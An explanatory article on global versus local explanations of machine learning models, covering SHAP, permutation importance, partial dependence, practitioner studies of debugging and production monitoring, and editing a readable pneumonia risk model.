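# Global explanations for debugging, validating and monitoring machine learning models

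## Explaining a whole model and explaining one prediction

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs a set of features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with a label, such as whether the patient was still alive ten years later. Training adjusts the function until its outputs come close to the labels. A loss function measures the remaining gap, often as the square of the difference between output and label (squared error). Developers then validate the model by checking whether it is fit for its intended use, and release it if it passes. They monitor it while people use it, and eventually update or retire it. These stages make up the model's lifecycle.

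Few modern models are simple enough to read directly. The mortality-risk model that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained in *Explainable AI for Trees*, for example, adds up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees. An explanation is a readable account of what such a model does. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a patient's high risk score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs, such as how it treats blood pressure across all the patients it will score. Calderon and Reichart (2024) argue in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of research on explaining language-processing models, that a physician treating one patient needs a local explanation, while a scientist looking for broad patterns is better served by a global one.

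### One definition, two regions

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, put the distinction formally. Let $f$ be the model and let $T$ be a second, simpler model with the same inputs. Choose a region $A$ of the input space. $L(T,f,A)$ measures how badly $T$ imitates $f$ on $A$, and $\Omega(T)$ measures how complicated $T$ is, for instance by counting its rules. Then $T$ explains $f$ on $A$ if

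$$L(T,f,A)\le \inf_{T'}L(T',f,A)+\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(T)\le\kappa .$$

In words, $T$ imitates $f$ nearly as well as any candidate of its kind can, and its complexity stays under a fixed limit. The definitions of local and global explanations differ only in $A$, which is the set of inputs within some distance of the one in question for a local explanation and the region where people intend to use the model for a global one.

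The simpler model $T$ is a surrogate model, meaning a readable model that people train to imitate a complex one. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the complex model's.

A toy model shows how much the region matters. The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ multiplies two features, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its output always equals the label. Suppose the local region around an input contains every input that differs from it in at most one feature. Around (+1, +1), the linear surrogate $x_1+x_2-1$ reproduces $f$ exactly on all three inputs, and a reader would correctly conclude that raising $x_1$ raises the output in this region. Around (+1, −1), the exact surrogate is $1-x_1+x_2$, and a reader would correctly conclude that raising $x_1$ lowers the output in that region.

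The best linear surrogate over all four inputs is the constant 0, which is off by 1 on every input. It still satisfies the definition if the candidates are linear models, since no other linear model does better. A developer therefore needs to know the surrogate's fidelity as well as the surrogate itself. A decision tree that splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ reproduces $f$ exactly, but it has a few more rules.

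### Four summaries of the toy model

Many commonly used explanations are lists of scores rather than surrogate models. These scores, called feature attributions, measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. The best-known kind is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give the version in widest use. Write $v_S(x)$ for the model's average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all other features take values at random from the data: $v_S(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{S^c})]$. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ at input $x$ is

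$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-v_S(x)\bigr).$$

The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, measuring how much the average output changes when feature $i$ is added, and averaging that change over all possible orders. SHAP is the common family of tools for computing these values.

In the toy model, knowing $x_1$ alone leaves the average output at 0, because $x_2$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Adding $x_1$ first therefore changes nothing, while adding it second changes the average output from 0 to $x_1x_2$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of these two changes, which is +0.5 when the output is +1 and −0.5 when the output is −1. The same holds for $x_2$.

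To get a global score, a developer has to combine these values across the data. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) sets out two ways of doing so. Averaging with the signs left on plays down features whose influence changes direction. Averaging the magnitudes picks out the most active features whatever their direction, and gives the standard score, mean absolute SHAP:

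$$\bar\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_i(X)| .$$

For $x_1$ the signed average is 0 and the mean absolute value is 0.5.

Permutation importance bypasses scores for single predictions. The analyst shuffles one feature's column in the data, so that each row receives some other row's value, and records how much the loss rises. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such measures, write it as

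$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j})\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(Y,f(X)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Shuffling $x_1$ leaves half the rows with the value they had before, and their error stays at 0. In the other half the sign of the output flips, which puts it 2 away from the label, a squared error of 4. Mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to 2. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio, the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before. That version has no value here, since the original loss is 0.

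Partial dependence describes an effect instead of an importance. The analyst sets feature $j$ to a value $a$ in every row and averages the model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(a)=\mathbb{E}[f(a,X_{-j})].$$

For the toy model the result is 0 at $a=+1$ and 0 at $a=-1$, so the plot is a flat line.

| Summary of $x_1$ | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average of Shapley values | 0 | On balance, does $x_1$ push outputs up or down? |
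| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | How far does $x_1$ typically move an output, in either direction? |
| Partial dependence | 0 at both values | How does the average output change as $x_1$ changes? |
| Permutation importance | 2 | How much accuracy does this model lose when $x_1$ turns to noise? |

All four results are correct. They differ because $x_1$ affects the prediction only in combination with $x_2$. Partial dependence is $v_S$ when $S$ contains a single feature, so it measures only the effect of $x_1$ when it is added first, which is zero. Shapley values also count the order in which $x_1$ is added second. Averaging them with their signs lets +0.5 cancel −0.5, while averaging their magnitudes avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. Permutation importance is on the scale of the loss, so its value of 2 can't be compared directly with the mean Shapley magnitude of 0.5.

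More detailed plots recover some of what the averages lose. An individual conditional expectation plot draws one curve per input, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) points out that a partial dependence plot is the average of those curves. In the toy model, the curve for inputs with $x_2=+1$ rises from −1 to +1 and the curve for $x_2=-1$ falls from +1 to −1, so their average is flat. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) rightly calls such a flat line misleading. Another remedy, from Lundberg and colleagues, splits each Shapley value into the feature's own effect and its interactions with other features. For $x_1$, the feature's own effect is 0 and the interaction accounts for the whole ±0.5.

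The same trouble arises with trained models. The toy function, with its values recoded as 0 and 1, is the logical operation XOR. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports an experiment in which XGBoost, a tree-building program, learned XOR from data. SHAP gave both features the same score, 3.19, but XGBoost's built-in importance gave one feature all the weight and the other none, although the two play identical roles. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use XOR to show that a feature with high permutation importance does not necessarily predict the label on its own, contrary to a common misreading. In XOR, $x_1$ alone carries no information about the label.

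### What a single ranking leaves out

Global SHAP reports usually list features in order of mean absolute SHAP value. *φ-Table* (2025) observes that this format omits the direction of effect, uncertainty and any measure of stability.

Still, there is a good argument for building global explanations from local ones. A local explanation covers only one input, so it can match the model more closely, and Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for tree-based models, which made it practical to explain every row of a dataset. Their preferred plot shows one dot per person for each feature, positioned by that person's Shapley value. For mortality data on 14,407 Americans, the plot had long tails for many medical tests, which meant that a test could rank low in average importance and still dominate the prediction for a few people with extreme readings. A bar chart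 of averages combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. Plotting Shapley values against blood pressure also showed that a systolic reading of 180 added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones, a difference that a partial dependence curve would average into one number.

Developers also use the ranking to drop features whose scores are close to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that this is unsafe. They constructed a function on ring-shaped data whose output depends on feature 1, yet whose SHAP value for feature 1 is 0 at every point on the ring. This is possible because $v_S$ mixes values from different rows and so evaluates the model at points off the ring, where there are no data. They chose the outputs there to cancel the feature's effect. To fix this, they propose shuffling every column of the data independently before computing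 the scores. If a feature's SHAP value is then 0 across all the combinations that shuffling can produce, the model's output does not depend on that feature anywhere among them. The shuffle changes nothing for the toy model, because its features are already independent. The result removes a guarantee that many users had assumed, but because the function was designed to fail, it leaves open how often ordinary trained models behave this way.

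### How developers read different rankings

In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington studied what this averaging means for working developers. They began in the summer of 2020 by interviewing ten people who already used explanation tools, nine of whom used SHAP. The interviews were about tools in general, but all ten participants said they used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. They used the rankings to check that the top features made sense, to choose features for closer study and to describe models to colleagues. Several knew that the average could mislead.

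Seven of the ten came back for the main study, an interview of about an hour. Four looked at a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. The three who worked most with medical data looked at a model of mortality risk. Each participant first saw a notebook with the standard SHAP ranking and detailed plots for every feature. A second notebook added three more rankings from the same scores:

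- the range, from a feature's lowest score to its highest, which brings out features that matter greatly for at least a few people;
- the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which ignores extreme cases;
- the share of people for whom the feature is among the three most influential.

With each notebook, participants described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field and what they would do next to debug it.

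Some features ranked very differently depending on the measure. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%.

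Five of the seven participants took such disagreements as a reason to investigate. One traced the odd position of capital gain to outliers in the training data. Another followed up a feature from the top-three ranking and found a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that suggested missing or mistyped data. Three participants looked for features that ranked high on every list and trusted those more. Participants became less sure of their first answers about the model, and one said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". The plots in the first notebook already contained the underlying information, but participants had not used it enough to make those answers more cautious. Their main complaint was the time required, and one doubted that developers on a deadline would bother to compare four rankings.

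This study is exploratory, as its authors acknowledge. It had seven experienced participants, used two small datasets and gave participants less than an hour with the new rankings. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the change could have come from looking at the model a second time. The interviewers did not score the answers against a known truth. The drop in confidence seems reasonable, given how much the single ranking left out, but the study cannot establish that participants ended up with a more accurate picture. The suspicious blood pressure readings are its most concrete evidence that a different summary can help someone debug.

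### Global by aggregation and global by construction

Each ranking in that study summarizes scores for single predictions. Other methods define a quantity for the whole population and divide it directly among the features. One such method is SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduce in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to predictive power, the drop in average loss when the model has access to a set of features. In the toy model, the squared error is 1 with no features, still 1 with either feature alone, and 0 with both. SAGE therefore gives each feature 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full improvement of 1.

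Simpler methods capture only part of this. A method that tests each feature by itself would give $x_1$ a score of 0. A method that retrains the model without $x_1$ would give it 1, since the best remaining strategy is to predict 0 every time. Permutation importance is 2, because the existing model still uses the scrambled column and makes large errors, whereas a retrained model learns to do without it. Burk and colleagues distinguish between a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and in the process that generated the data. Someone about to release a model needs the figure for that model. Retraining may produce a different model, and Fisher and colleagues stress that equally accurate models can rely on quite different features.

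SAGE also makes clear where aggregation goes wrong. Covert and colleagues show that its scores equal the plain average of Shapley values that explain the loss on each input instead of the output. In the toy model $x_1$ improves every prediction, so its loss-based value is +0.5 on all four inputs and nothing cancels. Averaging is harmless in that case. It does damage when the scores explain outputs, because their signs can change from case to case. (Tracking such loss-based values over time is also one way to monitor a model in use.)

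Measures that start from the population also have stronger statistical support. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that most global methods have proofs that their estimates converge and ways to test those estimates, while popular local methods still have little theory behind them. Even a precise estimate can be wrong for the purpose, however, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using a global Shapley score to decide which features to keep unless the score's definition matches the goal of the selection.

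A global explanation can also be a set of features without scores. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set $K$ such that two random inputs with the same values on $K$ usually receive the same output. Their measure averages a local measure, which holds one input fixed, over all inputs. For the toy model, the set containing only $x_1$ achieves 50%, which is chance level, and the set containing both features achieves 100%. The set shows that the two features matter together, which a ranking cannot express. It shows which features determine the output but, unlike a surrogate model, gives no rule for computing it.

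The methods so far need only a model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes labels. With a neural network, developers can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the input or output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary, and people can interpret many of these items. Calderon and Reichart class both methods as global because they describe the network across a distribution of inputs, although a probe can also give a reading for a single input. They caution that a network may encode a property without using it. For example, a probe might recover $x_1$ from a layer whose contents never reach the output. Similarly, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,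 2026) reports that many of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary items may play no causal part in what the network does.

Averaging SHAP scores across sentences also loses information about the direction of effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP scores for the dictionary items of a sparse autoencoder and compared local scores with their global average on 100 sentences. It measured each item's real effect by switching the item off. The local scores gave the direction of an item's effect more accurately, even when the comparison covered only items active in the sentence. They also seemed better at ranking items by importance, but that advantage disappeared when only active items were compared.

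## What developers ask of explanations before and after release

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first study of how organisations use explanations of their models. The study drew on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, which sells monitoring software, led about twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other interviews were with about thirty people at about twenty organisations, who described how their organisations already used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

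The data scientists without tools mostly struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, in which regions of the input space it performed below average, and which features they could drop. One had 60 features and suspected that five would be enough. In finance, where internal risk and legal teams had to audit every model, people wanted to check whether small changes to an input caused unexpectedly large changes in the output.

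Several developers worried about drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to compare that drift with the feature's importance to the model. Without that comparison, a large shift in a feature that the model barely uses looks more alarming than a small shift in one that dominates its predictions.

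Most of these questions concern a whole population of inputs, but where organisations had explanation tools, these mainly explained single predictions. The most common technique was feature attribution, most often with Shapley values, which engineers used mainly to check models before release. No interviewee reported deploying a global technique, although some had studied them in research.

The count of zero depends partly on how one defines "global". Bhatt and colleagues were studying local techniques, and their examples of global ones were methods such as surrogate models and prototypical inputs. Two of the organisations they studied were already averaging results for single inputs to compare models. One content moderation team, for instance, computed the smallest change that would let an image evade its detector, averaged this over a random sample of test images, and used the average to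 compare versions. The developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed in 2020 also used averaged SHAP rankings. Some developers were evidently using global summaries by then, even if few organisations had made them a formal part of release or monitoring.

Two companies in the study by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to summarize explanations across many predictions. One, which explained credit models to risk analysts before launch, planned to average Shapley values by predicted class, so that analysts could see what mattered most, on average, for people the model turned down. The other detected drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected an output. These showed that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could review heatmaps for one video,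 but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps did not help, presumably because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. They considered grouping similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to label each group by hand.

### Builders, breakers and the system around the model

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. They found the participants through acquaintances and referrals. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. Hong and colleagues distinguished three roles. Model builders design and test a model and connect it to the company's data. "Model breakers", such as physicians, product managers and auditors, know the domain or the law and look for faults, often without knowing much about machine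 learning. Model consumers use the output. One person can have more than one role.

Before release, builders worked with breakers to write test cases on which the model should behave in a known way. They also ranked features to see whether the most important ones were plausible. One consultant found the top features mostly banal and learned more from the fifth and sixth. Participants said comparing models was one of their most frequent tasks, but they had no established method or common set of tools for it. Teams faced the same difficulty after release whenever they wanted to replace an old version with a new one.

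Once a model was in use, builders often could not tell whether a problem came from the model. One participant described a model that went into the company's infrastructure with the parameters from its previous use because a data scientist had not wanted to review them. It was gruelling to work out whether the model or the software around it had caused the problem, and then to find the right people to fix it. A global explanation covers only the model, so it can show that the model relies heavily on a feature, but not that another team's software has started to fill that feature with zeros.

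### Which alerts matter

By 2022, monitoring had become a specialty with its own tools. In *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners, averaging 2.7 years in the field, who built monitoring tools or needed them. All 13 saw monitoring as covering model performance and data drift, and five stressed fairness and model versions. One used drift in predictions as a stand-in for performance, which developers often cannot measure until the true outcomes are known.

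Interviewees wanted a monitoring system to find slices, groups of inputs that share a property and on which a model does unusually badly. They wanted help tracing the cause and deciding what to do, but did not want the system to retrain the model on its own. They also worried about alert fatigue. One had worked on an app whose usage peaked every weekend, a regular shift that developers did not need to be alerted to. Interviewees said they lacked reliable ways to tell such harmless drift from drift that required action. All 13 emphasised how hard it was to adapt a monitoring system to the needs of a particular field. Shergadwala and colleagues heard some of this second-hand, since several interviewees were describing what their customers wanted.

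### What changed by 2025 and 2026

The newer studies largely confirm that diagnosis is the weak point. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked each group to walk through real incidents and catalogued the information that teams recorded. Six groups tracked statistics on predictions, five tracked statistics on the inputs that reached the model, and four tracked outcomes such as conversion rates. The catalogue contains no feature attributions, so these teams were not routinely recording a link between drift and the features that matter to the model, which the organisation in the 2020 interviews had asked for. The researchers did not ask about explanation tools by name, so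 occasional use may have gone unmentioned.

Six of the seven groups reported faults in their data, the most common kind of failure. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the intake of source data. Only two groups had diagrams of how data flowed from source to feature. As in 2022, participants could easily detect a shift but struggled to tell whether it was a technical failure or a harmless change, and they often asked business analysts to explain it.

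Comparing groups of customers helped at least one team diagnose a problem. Predictions shifted in every group at once, although with different symptoms, so the team suspected an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that fed the model. Another problem came from retraining. One participant described models that had adapted to a temporary event and then did worse once it ended. Before replacing a model, that team would have needed to know what the retrained version had learned from the recent data.

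Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion on much weaker evidence. Their recruitment survey drew 228 responses, but they had interviewed only four people, all academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. Tools helped these researchers build and train networks and notice problems, but did little to help them find the causes. They still relied on print statements and their own scripts. One had discovered that a model did especially badly on one slice of the data, names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, and retrained it on additional datasets rich in such names.

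A survey from the same year fits less well with the interviews. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, collected answers from 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 63 of whom came mainly through LinkedIn messages and 28 through a paid recruitment site. Of the 91, 77% monitored their systems. When the survey offered a list of possible improvements to monitoring tools, explanations of problems and their root causes received only 7% of the choices. Automated setup received 19% and better performance monitoring 18%. Explainability also received just 4% of the choices when respondents picked which aspects of a system to monitor. (These percentages are evidently shares of all choices made, since they add up to about 100, so they do not show how many people chose each option.)

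Interviewees in the earlier studies had put much more weight on root causes. The survey's list of options may partly explain the difference, because it also included recommended fixes, which received 12% of the choices, and automatic resolution, which received 10%. Someone who wants an explanation in order to repair a model may well choose the repair when both are available. Even so, the survey gives reason not to assume that developers want explanations for their own sake.

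The sharpest contrast with 2020 comes from news organisations. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine of them, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. No organisation explicitly reported using explanation algorithms. Three had internal dashboards, which they used mainly to show editors what the recommendation system was doing. Debugging was mostly manual. For example, an engineer might pick a few users and check what the model recommended to them.

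Bhatt and colleagues had found feature attribution in use in many industries, but had recruited largely among members of an organisation concerned with responsible AI and asked them specifically about explanations. Kareem and colleagues chose organisations by sector, which probably better reflects ordinary practice in that sector. Their count may still miss informal use, since one product manager guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". Some participants were content with manual checks. Others wanted to understand their models better, including one who would have welcomed a method that caught everything that could go wrong but knew of none.

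*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature, such as company blogs and tool documentation. It found that software now does much of the observation, detection and reporting, while people still do much of the configuration, investigation and response. No source covered the entire system around a model, the gap that Hong and colleagues' participants had encountered six years earlier. The review lists changes in feature attribution among the properties that a team can monitor, although the focus groups did not record such changes. Developers have little published evidence to help them judge whether a monitoring tool would be useful. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine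 evaluated monitoring in live use.

### Satisfied users who cannot check the answer

People who use explanations tend to like them. For *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people with experience of explaining models. Their main results cover the 34 who had applied explanation methods to a model after training, and exclude nine who had worked only with models simple enough to read directly. Twenty-four of the 34 worked in academia and six in industry, so the results describe researchers better than product teams. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

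Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of the 34 respondents, while understanding patterns in data and increasing trust were each goals for 58.8%. Feature attribution was by far the most popular kind of method, at 70.6%, but respondents named 16 techniques within it. They chose methods more often for being easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than for being supported by rigorous research (29.4%).

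The respondents' difficulties came afterwards, when 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing workflow. Eight people (23.5%) had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected. That is an especially poor test in debugging, where the useful explanation is often the one that contradicts the developer's expectations.

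Of the respondents, 44.1% said the explanation methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. Only one reported no help at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and they cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The ratings show that people found the tools worth using, but don't establish that the tools led them to the right conclusions. The survey also did not separate local from global explanations, so we can't tell which kind helped. The nine people who used only readable models rated them more highly, with seven saying they had helped significantly and two saying moderately.

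### When developers need to explain one prediction

Some decisions do depend on a single output. Hong and colleagues interviewed a physician who had worked on a mortality model and wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critically ill patient in intensive care. An average over thousands of patients would hide such an error. Bank staff have to tell a customer why the model led to a refusal, and they also want to know what would change it to an approval. At one of the news organisations, a recommendation system paired an article about arson attacks on a synagogue with one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected that this might be inappropriate.

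For a developer, though, a local explanation is often only the start. Suppose it shows that a critically ill patient received a low risk score because a blood test was missing. The developer still has to answer global questions, such as how many other patients lack that test and whether the model treats them the same way.

The table below groups the questions from these studies by stage. Its last column classifies each question using the definitions of local and global explanations, since the researchers mostly did not do so themselves.

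| Stage | Question | Decision at stake | Answer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Which features could the model do without? | Which features to drop | Global |
| Training | Where does the model do worse than average? | What data to collect or which features to add | Global |
| Validation | Does the model rely on features that a domain expert finds plausible? | Whether to release the model or revise it | Global, plus local checks on test cases |
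| Validation | Do small changes to inputs cause large changes in outputs? | Whether the model passes an audit | Local at each input, global for the model as a whole |
| Validation or monitoring | Why did the model make this severe error? | Whether to stop using the model, and what to repair | Local first, then global to find similar cases |
| Release and use | Why did the model turn down this applicant? | What to tell the applicant, and whether to override the model | Local |
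| Monitoring | Has drift reached the features that matter most to the model? | Whether to investigate an alert or ignore it | Global |
| Monitoring | Which groups of inputs changed, and did they change together? | Whether to look for a fault in the data, the model or the outside world | Global |
| Update | How does the new version behave differently from the old one? | Whether to replace the old version | Global |
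| Update | Did retraining teach the model a temporary pattern? | Whether to keep the retrained model or go back | Global |

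## A pneumonia risk model that could be read in full

A feature ranking shows which features a model relies on, but a domain expert who has to approve the model also needs to know how it uses each one. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a medical model small enough for an expert to read in full.

Their case began in the mid-1990s, when a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

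A less accurate method produced readable rules, and one of them linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without that treatment.

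The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

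A test on held-out patients could not have exposed the fault. Those patients came from the same data, in which doctors had treated asthma the same way, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk predicted their outcomes well. The labels recorded who died under the care they received, but the admission decision depended on what would happen without that care. More data of the same kind would not have helped. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and argued that it would still be unsafe until an expert could understand and edit it.

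### The readable model and its rivals

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. It had 46 features, from age and medical history to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC on pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
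| LogitBoost (many decision trees, added up) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one curve per feature | 0.854 |
| Additive model with selected pairs | 0.858 |

The readable models did best, although the differences are small and the table contains no neural network. On this dataset, neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, slightly more than the best additive model's margin of 0.014. Using a readable model therefore sacrificed little accuracy here, and possibly none.

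### One curve per feature

The winning model is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It computes the log-odds of death, where $p$ is the probability of death, as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and $P$ is a short list of feature pairs, each with a heat map $f_{ij}$. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and heat maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A model of this form could reproduce the toy function $x_1x_2$ with two flat curves and one heat map.

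These plots are the model itself, not a surrogate for it, so *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls them an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. If a feature appears in no pair, its curve differs from its partial dependence plot on the log-odds scale only by a constant.

The explainable boosting machine is a popular version of this model. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) sets out how it fits the curves, which in outline goes as follows:

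1. The program divides each feature's range into bins and starts every curve at zero.
2. It fits a small decision tree, using only the first feature, to the errors that remain, and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve.
3. It does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. The small steps keep the order of the features from mattering much.
4. Once the curves are in place, it looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors and fits heat maps for the best ones.

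The program also repeats the fitting on resampled data and averages the results, a procedure called bagging. The spread between repetitions gives rough error bars. Because the curves come from trees and bins, they rise and fall in steps.

To read a curve, one finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and looks up the curve's height there. A positive height raises the predicted risk. In the pneumonia model, the age curve was at −0.27 below age 50, crossed zero at about 70 and reached +0.35 at 86. A height of +0.35 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.4.

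The asthma pattern was easy to see. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason, and the earlier project had not recognised either pattern. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal readings as 0.

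### Editing the asthma curve

Suppose an 86-year-old patient arrives with rapid breathing and a history of asthma. The baseline is −2.20, or a risk of about 10%, and age adds 0.35. The remaining numbers are invented, since Caruana and colleagues published the asthma curve only as a graph. Rapid breathing adds 0.40, and all other terms are zero. The fitting program shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. If a tenth of them have asthma, the asthma curve might be −0.36 for those who have it and +0.04 for those who don't.

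The total is then −2.20 + 0.35 + 0.40 − 0.36 = −1.81, and the predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{1.81})$, or 14.1%.

| Asthma curve | Risk with asthma | Risk for the same patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.36 and +0.04) | 14.1% | 19.6% |
| Deleted (0 and 0) | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Reversed (+0.36 and −0.04) | 25.2% | 18.4% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, deleting the asthma curve changes the decision for the patient with asthma. It also slightly lowers the predicted risk for patients without asthma. The other curves stay the same. Deletion makes asthma neutral, but a physician who believes that untreated asthmatics are in greater danger would want asthma to raise the predicted risk. The hospital can't estimate by how much from its records, because most of the asthmatics in them received intensive care.

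If the asthma feature is removed and the model is retrained, the new model could recover part of the asthma effect from related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Deleting only the asthma curve does not change how the model uses those features, but if asthma also appears in a heat map, the editor has to correct that as well.

### Editing tools and patients

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing such curves. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. The program recalculates accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects, shows what else the affected patients have in common, and keeps a log so that users can undo any change.

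The team used it on the pneumonia model with one of its physicians. They removed the asthma effect and smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87. They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. This last edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and changed two correct predictions of survival into false alarms.

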